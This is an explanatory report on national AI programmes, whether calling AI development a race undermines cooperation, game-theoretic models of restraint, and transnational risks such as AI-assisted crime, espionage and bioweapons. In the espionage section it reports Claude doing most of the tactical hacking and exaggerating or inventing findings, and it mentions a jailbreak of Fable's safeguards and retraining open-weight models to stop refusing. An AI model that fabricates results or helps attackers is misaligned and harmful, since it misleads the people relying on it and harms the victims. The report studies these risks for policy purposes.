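# National AI programmes and shared AI risks: does calling it a race undermine cooperation?

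## What is an AI race, and what does calling it one add?

Many governments are trying to secure artificial intelligence (AI) of their own. They fund research and data centres, restrict exports of advanced chips and publish plans for national leadership, to strengthen both their economies and their armed forces. Some dangers of AI cross borders. A terrorist can misuse a model that a company trained on another continent, and a system that escapes its developers' control may do damage far from where they built it. No state can fully deal with such dangers alone. Yet politicians and company heads often describe AI development as a race that one country will win and the others will lose. Critics say this language makes it harder to cooperate on the shared dangers. Others reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it, and that different wording would have very little effect.

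### The terms

A *national AI capability programme* is a government's plan and spending to have advanced AI developed, run or controlled within its own country. Such a programme need not aim for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some governments want only enough computing power to run other people's models in their own country.

Much of the argument about AI races concerns systems that may be built later. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans. These thresholds are imprecise, and papers define AGI differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans, and notes that a few researchers think AGI already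 exists. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, instead defines AGI as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks.

A *transnational risk* is a danger that arises in one country and can do serious harm in others. The two that matter most here are misuse and loss of control. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, mainly by criminals and terrorists. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot easily stop the systems.

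Two older terms come from the study of war. In an *arms race*, rival states build up their weapons in response to each other. In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. This can start an arms race even if neither state wants a fight. As Abraham and colleagues explain, the dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. AI fits that description rather well, since a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so each side has to guess how far the other has got.

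### Competing, racing and talking about a race

States compete over AI when they act to get ahead of one another, but racing is narrower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a state races when the aim of reaching AGI first mainly drives its actions on AI development. They add that a race needs a clear finish. Countries compete over economic growth, but "there is no GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. The only finish they find plausible for AI is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. If no such lead is available, the country in second place can keep going and may catch up.

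*Race framing* describes AI development as a contest that one side wins and the others lose. President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is a clear example. A person can accept that the competition is real and still doubt this description. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin calls the competition with China and its risks real but questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that states are engaged in two separate contests with different rules and stakes, so advice on how to win "the race" is based on a mistaken description.

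### Three claims that need different evidence

People who object to calling AI development a race often make three claims at once: that states compete over AI, that this competition reduces safety and cooperation, and that describing it as a race does further harm. Someone can accept the first two claims and reject the third.

Of these, competition between states is the easiest to check, because budgets, export controls and official plans are mostly public. Abraham and colleagues note that successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions both to promote industry at home and to keep important technology from rivals, and that China and the European Union have launched similar initiatives. Spending alone does not show that states are competing, because a government might buy the same data centres even if it had no rivals. Better evidence is a measure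 that makes sense only as an attempt to outdo or hold back another state, such as a ban on selling chips to one country.

Ideally, researchers would test whether competition reduces safety and cooperation by comparing developers or governments under strong and weak competition, with other conditions the same. There are few such comparisons in history, so they turn to formal models, laboratory experiments and simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports that games with more realistic portrayals of American and Chinese leaders often ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed under time pressure to produce terms that satisfied both sides. These results are suggestive, but players in a simulation risk nothing and act within a scenario designed for them.

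To show that the race framing itself does harm, we would need cases where the words differ but the interests stay the same. A researcher could give two randomly chosen groups the same facts about Chinese and American AI, describe the situation as a race to only one group, and compare the policies they support. Other cases would be a government that stops talking about a race while its budget, rivals and fears stay the same, or two ministries with similar stakes that describe the same rival differently and then negotiate differently.

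Without such a comparison, it is very hard to separate the effect of calling it a race from the effect of the rivalry itself. For example, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican member of the House of Representatives who said that the United States was in an AI arms race with China, and senators of both parties who spoke of beating China or winning against it. It then attributes the willingness to give up regulation to arms-race framing. The framing may have had that effect, but fear of Chinese AI could also lead a lawmaker both to talk about a race and to oppose rules that might slow American companies. A lawmaker who already wanted fewer rules might also find the race a convenient argument.

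The same problem arises between governments. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. If China did start to race, American speeches might be part of the reason, but so might American chip controls, which Beijing would notice whatever language Washington used to describe them. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) already drew this distinction, discussing the risks of a race narrative as well as those of an actual race.

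### Two games with different lessons

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how words could matter. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their AI development for safety or to race. They choose at the same time, and neither can bind the other. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

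The *prisoner's dilemma* has these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by both restraining. A promise to restrain does not help unless something enforces it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise whether or not the other kept it.

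The *stag hunt* takes its name from a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Its payoffs differ in one respect that turns out to matter a great deal:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now, if B restrains, A does better to restrain too, getting 4 rather than 3. If B races, A still does better to race, getting 2 rather than 1. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither state gains by switching alone. Joint restraint is better for everyone, but a state that expects its rival to race will rationally race too.

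Suppose A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. At 60 per cent confidence, A should show restraint (2.8 against 2.6), while at 40 per cent it should race (2.4 against 2.2), even though the technology and the stakes are the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint gives 1 + 2*p* and racing gives 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point however confident A is.

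The threshold of one half comes from the payoffs in the table. It falls as racing becomes worse compared with joint restraint, so restraint then requires less trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the stag hunt a trust dilemma, uses payoffs with a larger gap: 10 each for joint restraint, 2 for a state that races alone, 0 for the state it leaves behind, and 1 each if both race. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than about 11 per cent likely to restrain.

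Race framing could do harm of its own most directly in a stag hunt, where a government that keeps announcing a race gives its rival grounds to expect one, and that expectation can be enough to make the rival race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the announcements would not have this effect because the rival would race anyway. Language might also matter by changing what governments believe the payoffs to be. A leader who often hears that the winner takes everything may come to value racing alone at 5 rather than 3. Because joint restraint is worth only 4, the leader would then see a prisoner's dilemma where there had been a stag hunt.

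### Which game does AI resemble?

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, an essay in *Fortune*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue for seeing AI as a stag hunt. A race, they say, concerns something that only one party can enjoy and that neither can easily stop the other from using. AI is roughly the opposite. A company can shut people out, as OpenAI did with users in China, but one person's use of a model need not deprive another of it, and anybody with suitable hardware can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases under open licences. Some economists, they write, associate goods of this sort with the stag hunt. The "stag", or shared prize, is both the gains from commercial development of AI and the joint prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other. To achieve both, they want trust, transparency and international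 institutions that can settle disputes.

This reasoning has two gaps. Babic and Wong contrast the stag hunt with the car duel in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which the driver who swerves first loses and both die if neither does. A driver who is sure the other will go straight should swerve, but hardly anyone who wants to race on AI reasons that way. Advocates of racing usually argue that if we don't build it, China will, and that this would be worse. That is a prisoner's dilemma, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out before rejecting it. Showing that AI is unlike the car duel does not answer that argument.

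The other gap is that the kind of good AI is does not determine the payoffs. Two countries can run the same model at the same time, but they cannot both be ahead militarily. Whether the situation is a stag hunt depends on how each state ranks the outcomes, and above all on whether it values joint restraint more than racing while the other holds back.

Abraham and colleagues give a condition for when that is so. Let *A* be the value of developing AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. Let *c* be the cost that both states bear if either one cuts back on safety to go faster, and let *x* be the chance, below one half, that a careful state still finishes first against a hasty one. If both are careful, each has an even chance. The states face a prisoner's dilemma when

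(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt when the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a state gains by speeding up alone. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that the careful state has one chance in four. Speeding up alone then adds 25 percentage points to a state's chance of a prize worth 8 more, a gain of 2. If the shared danger costs each state more than 2, it does better to stay careful so long as the other does.

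So Babic and Wong's conclusion holds if coming second is tolerable, if rushing only slightly improves the odds of winning, or if the shared danger is serious enough to outweigh the benefit of winning. Both governments also have to see it that way. If one of them thinks the danger is trivial, it will race regardless, and the other, knowing this, should race too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to establish the ranking in steps. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of a mutual race because of the risk of catastrophe, and then lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that it would bring lasting dominance. Racing alone is then worth exactly as much as joint restraint, and a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back. The game becomes a stag hunt only if cooperation brings some further benefit, and they argue that it does. Katzke and Futerman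 reach the same ranking by a different argument. They reason that anyone who believes superintelligence could overpower every army on Earth must also believe that losing control of it would be ruinous, so the danger increases with the size of the prize.

Not everyone models the race as a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. A bleaker possibility is that both sides prefer the race. This is true of any single round of the experimental game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Over the whole game, players do better by both staying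 safe only if the accumulated risk of disaster from unsafe play exceeds about 13 per cent. Governments that put the risk below such a threshold would see no reason to cooperate.

The answer may also differ by subject. Neither government gains by making the mistakes that Babic and Wong want to prevent, and a state can warn a rival that a dangerous system has escaped control without losing its place at the frontier. Two states could face a prisoner's dilemma over who builds the most powerful model and, at the same time, a stag hunt over accidents. If race framing itself does damage, it is likely to do so in the case of accidents, where the expectation of hostility could prevent cooperation that both sides would otherwise choose.

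## Why do governments want AI capabilities of their own?

How a government ranks the outcomes of a race depends on what it hopes to gain from AI. Most governments want faster growth and stronger armed forces, and many fear relying on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. A country can raise its productivity with imported AI, much as it can with imported tractors, but it cannot earn export revenue from AI it imports. It also may not want to need another country's permission to use its air defences.

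### The American and Chinese programmes

In his statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump writes that AI could change the global balance of power and create new industries, and that the United States must therefore hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

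The US administration relies heavily on private companies to develop AI capabilities. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, asks federal agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI and to limit funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. It calls for a financial market in computing power, so that universities and start-ups can buy what they need without signing long contracts with the biggest cloud companies. It also backs *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, partly because they could become global standards and the administration wants those standards to be American.

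Two of the recommendations directly concern rivals. One would have the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, which suggests that the government's interest in AI goes beyond economic growth. The other would have officials gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

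The armed forces have their own programme. On 9 January 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda intended to make it an "AI-first" force. The means include seven "Pace-Setting Projects", more computing power and aggressive demands for access to data, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The department intends to invest in areas where it thinks the country already has an edge, including computing, model innovation, capital markets and operational data, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

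Beijing has set out its aims in several documents, including a 2017 State Council plan, the 2025 AI+ Initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The 2017 plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, note that it ties basic research to uses in manufacturing, medicine and defence. Like Washington, Beijing cites both international competition and economic development as reasons for pursuing AI. In the AI+ text, quoted in Werbach (2025), *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the government calls AI "a new focus of international competition and a powerful engine of economic development".

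Much of the Chinese effort goes into getting firms to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China, explain that the government hopes this will help the economy move away from low-cost exports. They add that it has introduced policies to give large and small firms more computing power and data. They doubt that the government is racing to AGI, but it does want to rely less on foreign technology. A resolution that Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo drafted in 2024 includes plans to overcome China's technological chokepoints.

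The structure of each economy explains part of the difference. Carchidi and Soliman cite the analyst Micah Musser, who observed in 2023 that chatbots are less impressive in an economy based on manufacturing than in one based on professional services. China instead did well with AI in physical products. By July 2024, Baidu had 500 driverless taxis in Wuhan, then the world's largest self-driving network.

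### Programmes outside the two leading countries

Other governments have much less AI capability to build on. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that the EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside, and that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Nolan also reports that the European Commission responded with a package on 3 June 2026 that covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software.

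The European Commission wants about €422 billion of investment over ten years and aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The €422 billion is a target, and the Commission has yet to confirm where the money will come from. Its proposals on public procurement are cautious, with only around 10 per cent of cloud contracts having to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded an industry group that promotes European technology, called the package "very feeble".

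Britain has a strong research base and expertise in finance and the creative industries, but *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that the government's policies conflict. The government has picked AI as a growth industry while signalling that it will go easier on the dominant technology companies with which new British firms would have to compete. The essay also quotes Cambridge colleagues who complain that Britain invests in computing power and research without arranging for British institutions to adopt the results.

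India has invested in public digital systems and sells them abroad as the "India stack". It has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supply chains and counter Chinese AI. The Indian government evidently sees no contradiction, at least for now, between building its own systems and siding with America.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital to spend, and each wants to be ahead of the other in the region. Despite their wealth, the larger powers still constrain them. When Microsoft formed a partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, American policymakers hoped to draw the Emirates away from Chinese technology, but they also wanted to control where advanced American technology went. The partners later scaled back their plans, as Carchidi and Soliman recount.

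### Productivity, new industries and exports

Governments hope that AI will let each worker produce more, but they don't yet know how much more. The American plan identifies slow adoption in large organisations, especially in fields such as health care, as an obstacle. It asks the national standards institute to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. The Bennett School essay compares AI with electricity, another *general-purpose technology* (one with uses throughout the economy), which took decades to bring measurable gains in productivity. According to the essay, AI has not yet been shown to increase economic growth.

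Even if the gains from AI are large, a country may not need a frontier model of its own to get them. They would come from hospitals, factories and offices that use AI well, and those could use somebody else's model or a slightly older one. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. If the gap with the best American systems is only a few percentage points, she doubts that closing it would justify the cost.

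New industries give a government more reason to want companies at home, because much of the profit, skilled work and tax revenue stays where the companies are based. Exports add to these benefits. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Werbach quotes, describes the American aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so he is measuring success by market share. Customers who cannot easily switch suppliers are also easier to pressure, and Werbach says the administration expects foreign use of American AI to preserve its leverage.

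Chinese companies have instead sought foreign users by giving models away. Developers around the world build on open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect Beijing to keep supporting open releases because they earn goodwill. But they should give China less of the kind of leverage Washington wants, since nobody can take back a model that a user has already downloaded.

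### The fear of being cut off

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer, Americans included, to comply. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known case of the United States using export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

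The two products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to selected organisations. The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It objected that the flaws it had seen the technique find were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

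The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) offers another explanation, that the order extended American efforts to contain China and was meant to stop Chinese laboratories from *distilling* the models (training smaller models to imitate them). This is conjecture about motives, but it has some basis. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the administration was worried about misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. But the order was a blunt way to address that worry, because it also shut out the French, the British and the company's American customers.

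The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the government had already let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again the week before.

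European politicians took this as proof that Washington held a "kill switch", and the French council listed it alongside similar cases. In 2019 the software company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services.

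The June order may not have harmed those it cut off very much, since Anthropic's other models and rival companies' models stayed online throughout. The fear is mostly about a future cutoff, during a serious quarrel with Washington or a war. The French AI and Digital Council takes the June episode more seriously. It calls Europe's heavy reliance on American or Chinese models a first-order vulnerability when a supplier cuts off the latest cybersecurity models, such as Mythos.

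The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European experts want massive joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order, but a trade agreement with the US government might have, if the government had honoured it.

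A state that wants AI as insurance, rather than to win a race, needs a good enough model that nobody else can switch off, and it loses nothing when its neighbours have one too. That is why Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, could propose that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

### Can any country be self-sufficient?

One objection to these programmes is that no country can make everything an AI industry needs. According to the Bennett School essay, about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, many so specialised that only a few firms make them. Data centres need imported parts, and so do the power grids and communications networks that serve them. On this view, a government that tries to do without foreign suppliers will spend heavily and still depend on them.

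The usual reply is that partial control is still useful. If a country makes something its suppliers cannot do without, it can threaten to withhold that product, which gives the suppliers a reason not to cut the country off. Political scientists call the coercive use of such positions *weaponised interdependence*. China's investments in African and Central Asian infrastructure give it some leverage of this kind, and American control of chips and software gives the United States much more.

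The Netherlands shows that a small country can make a vital product and still not be free to sell it as it pleases. The Dutch company ASML makes advanced machines for manufacturing chips. When the first Trump administration wanted to keep such equipment from China, it had to ask the Dutch government for help, which suggests the Dutch had real leverage. But Carchidi and Soliman report that the Dutch did not renew the export licence, apparently under American pressure.

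It also matters a lot which part a country controls. The French council thinks data centres in France might help in negotiations with Washington, but warns that they would not stop the Americans from switching off an American service running in them. An open-weight model on the same machines would keep running. A government with enough computing power at home and a model it has already downloaded is therefore fairly well protected against a cut-off, though it would still need foreign chips to expand and somebody else's next model to keep up.

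Seeking leverage also carries risks. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes an escalating cycle in which the United States tightens its technology controls and China looks for its own pressure points in response, potentially in the Taiwan Strait.

### What armed forces expect from AI

Military planners expect AI to help with intelligence analysis, command decisions, cyber operations and weapons that act on their own. The public evidence for these benefits is very uneven.

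Intelligence agencies collect more material than people can read, and AI might find patterns in it sooner. In the summer of 2020, American analysts hired experts from Silicon Valley to train a neural network called Raven Sentry to warn of sudden bursts of political violence in Afghanistan. It learned from records of past violence, weather data, news reports, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Carchidi and Soliman report that, within months, attacks occurred in 70 per cent of the cases where the system put the chance at 80 to 90 per cent, its top band. The system was therefore somewhat overconfident. Human analysts were about as accurate but took much longer, so the gain was in speed. The result may not carry over from insurgents to a rival state, which could try to mislead such a system with false signals if it knew about it.

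Commanders hope to decide faster than their opponents. A summary by the US War Department describes one project to develop "battle management agents", AI systems to help run a battle, and another to turn intelligence into weapons more quickly. "Speed wins; speed dominates," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He told the department's AI office to devise measures of how quickly each project deploys AI and to report on them at least monthly. Those measures will not show whether commanders who use AI make better decisions.

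The case looks strongest in cyber operations, both attack and defence. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities, and it limited access to about 200 organisations, including the US government. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that count, but experts cited by Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, also think the model can exploit weaknesses at an unprecedented pace, and officials took the danger seriously enough to halt a commercial product. Werbach thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to give up using AI for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws still unknown to the software's makers.

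Autonomous weapons would choose or carry out some of their actions without a human operator. The War Department is working on swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves so that a few people can direct many. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told journalists after the June shutdown that the most capable models now go into drones, anti-drone defences and cybersecurity, and that these decide "who wins and who loses in warfare". He gave no figures, and there is some reason to doubt his claim about drones, because a small aircraft cannot carry the computers that run a frontier model and its radio link may fail or be jammed. For drones, having a compact model and being able to build many aircraft could matter more than having the best AI.

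### Gains that rivals can share

AI can make two countries richer at the same time, but it can't give each a military advantage over the other. Suppose it makes two equal economies each 10 per cent larger. Both populations are richer, although neither country has moved ahead. If AI makes both countries' armies 10 per cent stronger, neither is more likely to win a war between them, and both have paid for the improvement. If only one army improves, its chance of winning rises by as much as the other's falls.

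Medicine is probably the clearest shared gain. A drug that Chinese researchers discover with AI can cure American patients, and vice versa. Much of the productivity gain is also shared, because good methods spread and richer neighbours buy more. Market share is different, since a customer who chooses DeepSeek over OpenAI is one OpenAI loses. The customer's country benefits whichever company wins, but the Bennett School essay suggests that people mistake this contest between companies for one between countries.

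The armed forces, by contrast, often want AI to stay ahead of rivals. According to the Pentagon's AI strategy, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the military "must build on its lead over our adversaries". Every improvement on the other side reduces that lead. But some uses of AI could make both sides safer, such as helping them recognise a false alarm. Military planners also consider threats other than rivals, since faster analysis can warn of a terrorist attack.

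Abraham and colleagues derived a condition for when racing is worthwhile, which is that coming first must be worth much more than coming second. Whether this holds depends on the balance between the two kinds of gain. If most of the value of AI lies in growth and health, the runner-up does nearly as well as the winner and has little reason to cut corners, but if most of it lies in military power, second place may look intolerable. Economic gains can also turn into relative ones, because a larger economy can pay for a larger army. A government that expects war will therefore care about its rival's growth even when its own citizens share in the benefits.

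Rivals also have to guess at each other's reasons. The same data centre can serve hospitals and an intelligence agency, and a programme that one government sees as insurance against being cut off may look to others like preparation for dominance. The US and Chinese governments both state economic and military aims in the same documents, so neither can easily tell how much of the other's spending is for military purposes.

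## Which dangers from AI cross borders, and how strong is the evidence?

Whether two rivals have reason to restrain themselves depends partly on how much both would be harmed if either were careless, as the condition from Abraham and colleagues shows. The amount of harm depends on how much damage AI from one country can do in another. The evidence for such damage is good for computer crime and espionage, but much more mixed for biological weapons. For loss of control, the evidence so far consists of small incidents.

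### Crime and espionage

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies whose models criminals used. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money, apparently doing the work of a team alone. The campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations in several countries within a month, including government bodies, health-care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

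Later cases were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. At an airline, the intruders reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

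Nobody knows how much of this the criminals could have done without Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that gangs were stealing and selling data long before AI. The company also sees only its own users and picks out the most notable cases. In another study, of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they organise AI tools, and no longer by technical skill. But a count of banned accounts measures what the company caught, which may be very different from the damage done. The cases do show that people in one country are using a model from another to rob victims in a third.

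The espionage cases are harder to describe as shared dangers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002, against roughly 30 targets in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

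Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, although its report does not give the evidence. If the attribution is right, Beijing is unlikely to help catch the hackers. Other states are involved too. The 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking operator who went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The same operator stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The August 2025 report says North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, and that their wages were meant to help fund the country's weapons programmes. Because Anthropic is an American company, its threat reports are unlikely to describe American espionage.

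In many of the best-documented cases, the suspected attacker is a government or works for one, so it is only partly right to picture governments as united against criminals and terrorists. Governments may still have some reason to worry about methods they use themselves, because those methods spread. GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which other people can combine in the same way. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working. If a government helps develop such methods, criminals may later use them against its own banks.

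### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

The terrorist attack that people fear most is probably the release of an engineered disease. A pandemic would cross borders, but it is uncertain whether AI makes one more likely.

AI models do better than experts on some written tests of biology, but making a virus also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help people with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to work without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of mid-2025 alongside the internet, with the models' safety classifiers switched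 off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, the main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so the models brought no measurable benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group found the models less useful as the weeks went by.

Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74,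 which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers planned it assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the change. It is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. Whether a moderate effect would matter depends on how many people are trying to make a weapon, which the trial could not measure.

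Because of its other limits, the study could overstate or understate the danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that they did not. But the participants were novices, and a trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and might get more help from it. The models have also improved since, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

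In September 2026, Anthropic said that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models to be well below the level at which they could help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it released Fable 5 with stronger restrictions on biology as a precaution. This uncertainty is much weaker evidence of danger than a finding that the newer models would enable an attack.

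The same report describes five biological cases. The users were working scientists, most with links to state institutions or programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. One planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards limited that researcher to its weakest models, which it estimates gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

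None of the five was a terrorist. The nearest case in the report involved conventional weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. This is some evidence that violent groups want AI's help, but we can learn little from it about biology. Research on dangerous viruses can also cause a pandemic by accident. Rival states share an interest in preventing such accidents, even when the laboratory belongs to one of them.

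### Safeguards that depend on other countries

A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these powers once it publishes the model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The US government could halt Fable and Mythos in June only because Anthropic controlled every copy in use.

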